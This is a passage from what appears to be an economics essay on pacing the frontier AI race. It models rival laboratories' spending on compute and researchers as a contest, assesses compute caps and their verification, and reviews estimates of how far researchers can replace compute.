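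Other proposals limit something besides compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes among his principles for legislation a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Such a wait restricts AI labour, which does part of the researchers' work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge limits on research compute to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

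OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. These limits would cap a result of research, and laboratories could still choose their inputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two laboratories at the same loss limit could therefore keep competing in that stage.

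### Can both sides be held to the same limit?

The model assumes that both rivals face the same limit, whereas export controls restrict only one side. The side with more compute may not agree to equal amounts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among many machines, Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's advantage makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast.

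These figures imply an exponent of about 0.51 for compute. The next table applies this exponent to two laboratories at r = 1, assuming that the gap comes from cheaper compute and that the laboratories are otherwise equal. The table excludes the cost of the permitted compute, and amounts are again in billions of dollars.

| Agreement | Leader keeps on average | Follower keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
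| No limit | 42.9 | 11.9 |
| Small amounts, equal for both | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Small amounts, in a ratio of 3.5 to 1 | 54.5 | 23.5 |

The leader would reject equal limits but gain from limits that preserve its advantage. The follower would gain from either kind but prefer equal limits. An agreement is therefore possible in principle, but the two sides have opposite interests in its terms. A percentage limit like Larsen and Dean's favours the leader, at least until the follower can buy more chips.

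One country could also begin a slowdown alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models and algorithms to copy. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

Stricter limits are harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and larger sites could be deliberately hidden. Production records leave on the order of a million AI chips unaccounted for.

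At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days, but would need more than nine months for 10^26. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the 10^24 limit, which is why Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24. But inspectors would still have to find hidden chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold drops.

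A limit on research compute requires classifying how chips are used, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on research inputs needs audited reports of compute use, since a violator could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. To discourage relabelling, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

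In the fuller web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that determined evasion would defeat their basic checks. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that cheated could use 21 percent for research instead of 15. With a weight of 0.6 and r = 1, its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival would rise from 50 to 55 percent. The gain from cheating is much smaller than in the $1 billion example because a moderate limit leaves the honest rival with plenty of compute.

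### Does the effort move elsewhere?

In the example with equal rivals, neither laboratory uses the money it saves on compute to hire more researchers, because another researcher adds only as much to its chance of winning as before. This result depends on laboratories being free to return the money to investors. If each had raised $25 billion that it had to spend on research, a ban on compute would lead it to spend the full amount on researchers, and the ban would save nothing.

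That result also depends on multiplying the inputs. Hausken finds the opposite for a class of contests in which efforts are added together. In those contests, an additional kind of effort raises both players' payoffs and lowers rent dissipation, because the players cut back on another effort whose returns do not diminish. Removing the additional effort would reverse those gains, so a ban on compute could leave both laboratories worse off if researchers were a good enough replacement for it.

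If compute is capped, developers will most likely turn to better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the open model families Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute each original paper used. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Nine needed almost no operations, although some of those required many chips for a short test.

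The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more compute in total. But researchers short of compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett also found that the compute behind new innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a limit of around 1,000 H100s could slow algorithmic research by 2028. So a limit on compute probably slows this research somewhat but does not stop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that models would keep improving even if total compute were frozen.

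A fixed limit on training compute weakens over time because the compute needed for a given capability falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Those estimates come from years when compute was growing, so progress under a strict limit may be slower. Scher and colleagues would still restrict research on algorithms as well, because limiting only compute or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other. In the two-input example, also capping researchers at the same level on both sides would reduce r to zero and end the contest, but each side would then have two limits it could break.

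### What slower progress is worth

The contest model includes the money that a limit saves but not the time it adds. If both laboratories keep their researchers but lose 90% of their compute, and compute has a weight of 0.6, composite effort falls to a quarter of its former level and the expected wait for a breakthrough quadruples.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Larsen and Dean's limit cut research compute from 64 to 15 percent of a fixed stock, software progress would be roughly half as fast under this formula. It would slow further if AI does some of the labour, because the limit also covers AI systems working on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,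 by a year.

Delay makes the prize worth less to the laboratories. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, two equal rivals would still gain from a complete ban that delayed the prize by up to about five years. A leader that pays half its rival's price for compute gains much less from the ban, and a delay of about one year would cancel that gain. Laboratories could therefore oppose a limit that saves them money if they expect it to cause a long enough delay.

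In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress, arguing that the public would benefit if risk prevention could keep up. How much time this takes is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which is more than America's lead over China allows and would therefore require an international agreement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds less value in delay itself. In the paper's model, moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing capabilities reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as the best rule tested that also slows capabilities.

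Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At the same discount rate, each equal rival's $40 billion would be worth about $6 billion today if it came after a 20-year halt, far less than the $25 billion it could expect from racing. A halt that long has to be justified by the catastrophe it might prevent, because the laboratories' savings could not make up for the loss from delay.

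## Substitutes, complements and bottleneck inputs

With equal rivals, a ban on compute leaves each rival's spending on researchers at $10 billion, but this result depends on the Cobb-Douglas composite. Under Cobb-Douglas, one percent more researchers raises research effort by the same percentage whether a laboratory has plenty of compute or almost none. When compute is short, extra staff should matter less if researchers need compute to test their ideas, and more if they can work around the shortage. The CES family covers both cases by adding one parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ.

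### The CES composite

For any σ other than one, composite effort is

F = (Σ a_k·x_k^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights a_k still sum to one. If input k costs c_k per unit, the cheapest way to produce one unit of composite effort costs

u = (Σ a_k^σ·c_k^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)).

Three familiar production functions are limits of this formula.

| σ | Composite effort F | Cost of one unit, u |
|---|---|---|
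| 0 (Leontief) | the smallest x_k | the sum of the c_k |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | ∏ x_k^(a_k) | ∏ (c_k/a_k)^(a_k) |
| Infinity (perfect substitutes) | Σ a_k·x_k | the smallest c_k/a_k |

Under Cobb-Douglas, the choice of units does not affect the odds, but for other values of σ, changing the units changes the weights. The examples below therefore measure each input in multiples of its starting amount, so a laboratory with its original data centre and staff has one unit of each. F is then 1 at the start for every σ, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are the output elasticities of compute and researchers at that point. The value of σ matters only once the laboratory moves away from its starting mix of inputs.

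CES violates Axiom 5, the condition on rescaling a single input, but satisfies Rai and Sarin's weaker condition on rescaling all inputs together. Arbatskaya and Mialon suggest relaxing Axiom 5 in future work at the end of *Multi-activity contests*.

### The budget and the single input

Suppose a laboratory can buy any amount of every input at a constant price. A budget B then buys B/u units of composite effort, so the odds are

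p1/p2 = (B1/B2)^r · (u2/u1)^r.

Doubling one side's budget multiplies its odds by 2^r for any elasticity of substitution σ, so the decisiveness of the total budget is r. The earlier solution still holds, with Ω = (u1/u2)^r now calculated from the CES unit costs. If both rivals pay the same prices, Ω is 1 and σ has no effect on their spending or their chances of winning. The elasticity matters when their prices differ, because it determines how easily each rival can replace its expensive input with a cheaper one.

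The price of an input may also depend on the contest. Lagerlöf studies contests in which each side makes one investment upfront and another that it pays for only if it wins. The expected cost of the second falls when more contestants enter, because each is then less likely to win. If the two investments are easy to substitute for each other, contestants shift from the first to the second. If they are hard to substitute, the two rise or fall together. Paying researchers in shares that are worth little unless the laboratory wins resembles the second kind of investment.

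σ becomes much more important when a laboratory cannot buy more of some input, perhaps because of a quota or a shortage of electricity. Extra money then goes into the remaining inputs, and the decisiveness of input k alone is r times its output elasticity:

ε_k = a_k·x_k^ρ / Σ a_j·x_j^ρ.

Under Cobb-Douglas this is always a_k, but under other production functions it changes with the mix of inputs. The next table fixes compute at one unit and shows the decisiveness of researchers at r = 1.

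| Researchers, relative to the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

At σ = 0.5, the first doubling of staff raises research effort by 25 percent, but going from ten times the original staff to twenty raises it by only 3 percent. Without more compute, research effort cannot exceed 1.67 times its original level. A race can therefore be highly decisive in research effort but respond little to spending, if money can buy only an input that the laboratory already has in abundance. At σ = 2, the decisiveness of researchers instead approaches r as staff grows, because a large enough staff makes the fixed compute unimportant.

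Rai and Sarin also consider two cases with a fixed input. If a contestant's score is the sum of its inputs, the fixed input adds a constant to the score, which makes it a headstart like the one in Yu's success function. If the score is the product of the inputs, the fixed input scales up the effect of the others. A data centre that a laboratory already owns therefore raises its score even without researchers in the additive case, but contributes nothing without them in the multiplicative case.

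### A tenfold compute gap

Suppose an export quota leaves one country's laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute, and neither side can change how much compute it has. Both start with the same number of researchers, r is 1, and the weights are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for researchers. How many researchers would the laboratory with less compute need to match its rival, if the rival hired no more?

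Under Cobb-Douglas, the rival's advantage is 10^0.6, or about 4. The poor side needs R times the researchers, where R^0.4 = 10^0.6, so R = 10^1.5, or about 32. At σ = 2, the condition is

0.6·√10 + 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.4·√R,

which gives about 18. At σ = 0.5, the rival's composite effort is 1/(0.06 + 0.4) = 2.17, and the poor side's cannot rise above 1/0.6 = 1.67 however many people it hires.

| σ | Rival's composite effort | Poor side's chance with equal staffs | Researchers needed to draw level | Poor side's chance with unlimited researchers |
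|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 32% | no number is enough | 43% |
| 1 | 3.98 | 20% | 32 times | approaches 100% |
| 2 | 5.28 | 16% | 18 times | approaches 100% |
| Infinity | 6.40 | 14% | 14.5 times | approaches 100% |

Complementarity makes a compute gap less damaging at first but harder to close. When σ is 0.5, a laboratory with ten times the compute and no extra staff cannot use much of its advantage, so the poor side starts with a 32 percent chance instead of 20. But as the poor side hires, it soon runs out of compute for its new researchers. With these weights, hiring can make up for a tenfold gap only if σ is above about 0.68. At σ = 0.5, it can make up for any gap smaller than threefold, though a twofold gap takes four times the researchers. Existing estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of one, so it is unclear whether a country under such a quota could make up for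 the gap by hiring.

The rival will probably adjust its hiring too. If both sides can hire freely, each spends r·ε·p1·p2·v on researchers, where ε is its own output elasticity of researchers. Suppose pay is such that the compute-poor side keeps its original staff. Under Cobb-Douglas, the rival also keeps its original staff. At σ = 0.5, the rival hires 1.9 times as many researchers, because researchers are its scarce input, and the compute-poor side's chance of winning falls from 32 to 21 percent. At σ = 2, the rival cuts its staff to about a quarter and relies on its compute, and the compute-poor side's chance rises from 16 to 19 percent.

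Cheaper researchers would increase the difference between these cases. If researchers cost almost nothing, both sides would have as many as they could use. At σ = 0.5, effort would then be proportional to compute, and the poor side's chance of winning would fall to 9 percent. At σ = 2, the compute gap would hardly matter, and the odds would be close to even.

### Caps, bottlenecks and corner solutions

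σ also determines how much a common limit on compute saves. Take two equal rivals with r = 1 and a prize of $100 billion, each of which spends $15 billion on compute and $10 billion on researchers. A treaty then cuts each side's compute to a tenth, at the old price. Sums in the table are in billions of dollars.

| σ | Each rival's spending on researchers | Each rival's total spending | What each keeps on average | Research effort, relative to before |
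|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 44.7 | 14% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 38.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 54% |
| Infinity | 23.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 100% |

In the Leontief case, a laboratory limited to a tenth of its compute has work for only a tenth of its researchers. It hires no more than that, even though one percent more composite effort would add $250 million to its expected prize and cost only $25 million in compute and salaries. The cap on compute therefore caps all spending, and rent dissipation falls from 50 to 5 percent.

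If compute and researchers are perfect substitutes, a treaty capping compute neither saves money nor slows research, because each laboratory uses the money it no longer spends on chips to hire researchers. The argument for a cap, as a way to limit spending and to slow research, is therefore much stronger if the two inputs are complements. The result for perfect substitutes assumes that laboratories can hire more researchers without raising salaries. If talented researchers are scarce, a cap would slow research even if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is high.

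Perfect substitutes also produce corner solutions, in which a laboratory buys none of at least one input. It spends everything on the input with the lowest cost per unit of effect, c_k/a_k. In the example, this cost is 15/0.6 = 25 for compute and 10/0.4 = 25 for researchers, so any mix is equally good. If chips became one percent cheaper, the laboratory would dismiss all its researchers. For any finite σ above zero, it would keep some, because the first few units of a missing input are extremely productive.

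When σ is 1 or below, composite effort is zero if any input is zero, so every input is essential. This is true of every CES composite in that range, not only the multiplicative one, where σ = 1. At σ = 2, a laboratory that kept its original compute but had no researchers would still produce 0.6², or 36 percent, of its original effort.

### Hausken's additive contests

Hausken's alternative to the Cobb-Douglas composite adds the efforts, after raising each to a power of its own:

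F = Σ d_k·x_k^(m_k).

Here d_k is the impact of effort k, and m_k determines how quickly its returns diminish. Specialising is best if every m_k is one or more. If some m_k are below one, a player generally combines several efforts, starting with those whose first units help most.

In an example from Hausken, the prize is 10, all costs and impacts are 1, and the exponents are 1 for the first effort and 0.5 for the second. With the first effort alone, each player spends 2.5 and keeps 2.5 on average. With both available, each spends 2 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and keeps 2.75 on average. Rent dissipation falls from 50 to 45 percent. If the first effort becomes more expensive for one player, that player uses less of it and stops once its cost passes about 2.09.

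This is the opposite of what Arbatskaya and Mialon found, but adding the efforts together is only part of the reason. The second effort gives high returns on the first small amount spent and low returns after that, so the composite has decreasing returns to the total budget. At the equilibrium, one percent more spending raises F by only 0.9 percent. The decisiveness of the budget is therefore 0.9, and dissipation is half of that. When every exponent is one, returns are constant, and Hausken reports that players with equal cost-effectiveness dissipate half the prize, as in the contest with one effort.

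Hausken's players could also benefit from a ban if it covered the first effort rather than the second. If both used only the second, each would spend 1.25 and keep 3.75. But either could then gain by going back to the first, as with the limit on compute.

The axioms give no reason to prefer adding efforts over multiplying them, so the choice has to rest on how research works. Hausken replaces the strong scaling condition with one that permits any production function, then adds two axioms that assume efforts are additive and specify the form of each. Arbatskaya and Mialon at least derive their product from a condition about the odds, though that condition is hard to defend.

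Hausken's objection that contestants may not need every effort on a long list is persuasive only for inputs that are completely absent, which reduce the product to zero. In a product of ten equally important inputs, each has a weight of 0.1, so a laboratory that matches its rival on nine inputs but has a tenth as much of the other has only 21 percent less composite effort. With a thousandth as much, it still has about half its rival's composite effort. Shortages become less serious as the list gets longer.

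A modeller can also keep inputs complementary without making every one of them essential. One way is to nest the inputs by adding different brands of chip, which are close substitutes, into a single quantity of compute, and then combining compute with researchers at a lower σ. *When is a contest "additive"?* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2026) gives another example, in which two efforts enter as (1 + e1)·(1 + e2). A contestant with efforts of 0 and 3 scores 4, the same as one with efforts of 1 and 1. The ones could stand for things that every laboratory gets for free, such as published algorithms and public data. The nested version seems to describe AI research better, since a laboratory needs compute but not any particular brand of chip.

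### Other meanings of complementarity

Complementary inputs are easy to confuse with complementary prizes. *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields* (Stephenson, 2024) models complementary prizes. Each contestant divides a fixed budget among several battlefields, each with its own prize, which the contestants share according to Tullock's rule. A contestant's payoff is a CES function of its shares, with an elasticity of substitution below one. One of the paper's examples is ride-hailing firms, which compete for both drivers and passengers.

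Stephenson proves that there is exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, in which everyone divides their budget in proportion to the values of the prizes. This division depends neither on the elasticity nor on how decisive each battle is. Departing from it can hurt everyone. For example, with two equal prizes, two equal contestants and one particular elasticity, each contestant gets a payoff of 1/2 if both split their budgets evenly. If one puts a third into the first battlefield and two thirds into the second, while the other does the reverse, each gets only 4/9. In a race between two laboratories with complementary inputs of equal weight, the same two mistakes would not change their payoffs, because both would produce less research but the odds would still be even and the prize just as large.

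A contest may also require victory in several separate tasks. In Clark and Konrad (2005), in *Contests with multi-tasking*, two players compete in n tasks, each an independent Tullock contest with r = 1, and a player must win at least k of them to receive the prize. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player's total spending is

v·k·C(n, k) / 2^(n+1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. With one task this is v/4. If a government gave a $100 billion contract to whichever laboratory won two of three tests, each would spend $37.5 billion instead of $25 billion.

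In a contest decided by the number of tasks won, a large margin in one task cannot make up for a loss in another. If two laboratories are evenly matched in two of three tasks and one has an unlimited lead in the third, the leader wins overall only 75 percent of the time. The award rule creates this ceiling, although complementary inputs produce a similar one. A laboratory with ten times the compute might well use it to do better in all three tasks.

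Some economists also describe the *rivals'* efforts as complements or substitutes. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, argue that these terms do not work well in a contest, because one side's gain in winning probability is the other's loss. They ask whether extra effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort more or less effective. In Tullock's contest, it always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. At r = 1, for example, if the trailing side has one unit of effort, a small increase raises its chance of winning at a rate of 0.22 per unit when the leader has two units, but only 0.19 when the leader has three. This holds for composite effort at every σ, so compute and researchers can be strong complements inside each laboratory while the leader's research still discourages its rival.

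### When an additive tournament is enough

Economists often model contests as tournaments in which each contestant's output depends on effort and a random element, such as luck or skill, and the highest outputs win the prizes. The standard version adds effort and the random element together. Giebe and Gürtler ask which other production functions lead to an equivalent game. Two games are equivalent in this sense if a suitable relabelling of efforts gives every contestant the same expected payoff in both.

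Their answer uses the rate at which effort can replace luck without changing output. A contest is equivalent to the additive one exactly when this rate is a function of effort alone multiplied by a function of luck alone. If output is effort times luck, the rate is luck divided by effort, which meets the condition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing who ranks first. Cobb-Douglas and CES functions of effort and luck also meet the condition. The function e + θ + e·θ², where e is effort and θ is luck, does not.

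σ still matters, because the relabelling also changes the costs. When effort is replaced by its logarithm, a constant price per unit of effort becomes a cost that rises exponentially in the new variable. Equivalence to an additive tournament also does not mean that inputs are perfect substitutes.

Giebe and Gürtler prove a stricter condition for contests with several efforts. The rate of substitution between any two variables must have the same separable form and must not depend on the others. Tullock's rule corresponds to a tournament in which luck multiplies composite effort and follows a particular distribution. Among CES composites, only Cobb-Douglas makes this tournament meet the condition, because with any other the rate at which compute can replace luck depends on the number of researchers. For the other composites, the equivalence still holds if laboratories can buy every input at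 constant prices, since composite effort is then the only choice that matters. It also holds if both laboratories have the same fixed amount of compute and choose only their researchers.

Equivalent contests can still have different optimal prizes. Suppose there are at least three contestants, luck follows an exponential distribution, and an organiser with a fixed prize budget wants as much effort as possible. If output is effort plus luck, every division that gives nothing to the last contestant works equally well, but if output is effort times luck, the organiser should give everything to the winner. So how much a second-place reward would calm a race among several laboratories depends partly on whether luck adds the same amount to a laboratory's results whatever its effort, or multiplies what its effort achieves.

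## Estimates of how far researchers can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ from data on AI laboratories, using OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It finds that compute and researchers are strong substitutes if the input to research is raw computing power, but close to perfect complements if the input is experiments on the scale of the newest models.

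### Two elasticities from one dataset

Under a CES composite, a laboratory that wants the cheapest mix of experimental compute C and researchers R chooses a ratio C/R proportional to (w/c)^σ, where w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. In logarithms this is a straight line with slope σ:

ln(C/R) = σ·ln(w/c) + constant.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 firm-years, each covering one laboratory in one year. Every laboratory has its own constant, so the slope reflects changes within laboratories over time. The estimated slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory uses 380 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute rises 38-fold relative to its wage bill.

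The second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models. The relevant input is then the number of experiments near the frontier, x·C/T, where T is the compute used to train models and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term, (1 − σ)·ln T, and the slope on relative prices falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, so Whitfill and Wu interpret the estimate as roughly zero.

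The results differ because chips became cheaper while training runs became much larger. If the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows to use a thousand times as many operations, an experiment at frontier scale costs a hundred times as much. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of research spending. This suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if compute is measured in operations, whose price fell, but complements if it is measured in frontier experiments, whose price rose.

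Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Variation | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
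| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Leaving out 2024 avoids bias if AI systems were already doing some of the research that year. If researchers get better at using compute, their pay and their compute may rise together without any substitution. To avoid this second bias, the estimate in the last row uses only the part of relative wages predicted by local pay for skilled workers.

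The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below one and the main estimates are above it. Its 95 percent range, about 0.69 to 1.10, includes one, the Cobb-Douglas case. The range for 2020 onwards is 0.17 to 2.80, which covers almost every proposed value. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the method behind most of the standard errors is reliable only with many more than four laboratories. The case for strong substitution therefore depends heavily on how one prices compute and on data from before 2020.

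### What the data assume

Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

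If C is T/3, the left side of the regression is ln T − ln R − ln 3. Since ln T is also an explanatory variable, moving it and the constant to the right leaves only −ln R on the left and does not change the slope on prices. The figure of −0.10 therefore describes how headcount varied with relative wages at a given level of training compute. It cannot show how laboratories traded experiments against staff, because the data contain no changes in the number of experiments.

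The model also predicts that if experiments and researchers were perfect complements and the number of experiments stayed the same, each laboratory would have needed a constant number of staff. But OpenAI grew from dozens of people to well over a thousand. Either the number of experiments rose, contrary to the assumption, or the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above zero.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope, yet it does. This is only weak evidence against the first version, because the left side of the regression is itself calculated from training compute, so the slope could change even if the first version were true.

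The ratio of one third can be compared with estimates for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers. Denain and Wu took research and development spending from share offering documents for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations each model needed, how busy the chips were and what chips cost to rent.

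| Company | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute spending | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Whitfill and Wu assume 33 cents where this table has $3.40 to $9.40. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The press report's training figure may include a lot of work that Denain and Wu count as experiments, whereas the training compute in the regression comes from a database of individual models. The two papers also use different units. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

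An error in the level of the ratio does not by itself bias the estimate of σ. If every laboratory used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, the constant in the regression would absorb the difference and the estimate would not change. Differences between laboratories that stay constant over time do not bias it either. The estimate is biased only if the ratio changed systematically with prices. To bring the estimate down from 2.58 to one, the ratio of experimental to training compute would have had to fall 38-fold for each tenfold fall in the relative price of compute, which seems unlikely.

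The three percentages each cover about one year, so they can't show a drift, though they give some reason to suspect one. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a single video model, which accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training compute. Without that model's family, the figure falls to about 12 percent.

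A bigger problem for the estimate of 2.58 is that compute got cheaper during the same years in which investors became willing to pay for much more of it. The regression attributes all of the growth in compute use to the fall in price. Spending has kept rising since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Money from customers and investors explains far more of that increase than chip prices do.

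Errors in the headcounts may bias the first estimate of σ in the opposite direction. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and the regression assumes that researchers stayed a constant fraction of the total. If commercial staff grew faster than research staff, compute per researcher rose by more than measured, and the estimate is too low.

### What spending shares reveal

Output elasticities are easier to estimate than the elasticity of substitution, σ. When a lab uses the cheapest mix of inputs for a given output, its spending on each input is proportional to that input's output elasticity, which under Cobb-Douglas is the input's weight. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities sum to one, so each equals the input's share of the research budget.

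This holds for any CES composite, but outside Cobb-Douglas the elasticity it gives is valid only at the laboratory's current mix of inputs. A budget of 60 percent compute and 40 percent salaries is compatible with any σ, so estimating σ requires observing how the shares respond to a change in prices. If compute becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, its share falls when σ is below one and rises when σ is above one.

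The shares below come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The last column uses Denain and Wu's percentages to exclude final training runs, because those runs build a product from ideas researchers have already tested.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two | Share without final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 70% |
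| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% | unknown |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion also includes every cost other than compute, and all three staff figures include people who do no research, so compute's share of the research budget is probably higher than the fourth column shows. The compute weight of 0.6 used in the examples above is at the low end of this evidence, and 0.7 would fit the two Chinese companies better. Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 is lower than any of these shares.

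More recent figures for Anthropic are less informative about research. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's share prospectus, compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 55 percent of operating expenses. That includes the compute used to serve customers. R&D World puts the company's research and development spending in the first half of the year at $9.74 billion. Compute for all purposes cost about $8.9 billion in the same six months. If research used 60 percent of that compute, as it did in 2025, compute made up about 55 percent of the research budget. The share may well be lower, because sales have grown so much that serving customers probably uses a larger part of the compute.

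Staff have become expensive too. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each employee costs Anthropic more than $100,000 a month. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent between 45 and 90 chips around the clock. At these prices, a laboratory with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would rent roughly 70 to 140 chips per researcher.

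An input's share of the research budget equals its output elasticity only if the laboratory can buy as much of the input as it wants at a constant price. If chips are rationed, one more chip is worth more than it costs, and compute's share understates its elasticity. The share also understates the elasticity when additional chips cost more than the ones a laboratory already has. According to the prospectus quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. Suppose compute takes 60 percent of a research budget at its average price and salaries take the other 40 percent, but an extra unit of compute costs 50 percent more than that average. If all compute is valued at the price of the extra unit, the ratio of compute to salaries is 90 to 40, so the output elasticity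 of compute is about 0.69.

### The argument from manufacturing

Most of the debate over σ is about whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own development without more chips. Epoch AI has argued that limited compute could stop this acceleration early. It had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

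Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) He begins by working out what a given σ implies. If σ is below one and compute has a weight of a, the ceiling that fixed compute sets on research effort is

(1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

times the starting level. Davidson uses equal weights and rounds the manufacturing estimate slightly, which gives a ceiling of about six. The economic estimates he knows of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings between about 2 and 100.

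He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, think of better ideas and make every piece of software more efficient. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He therefore prefers a range of about 0.83 to 1 for σ.

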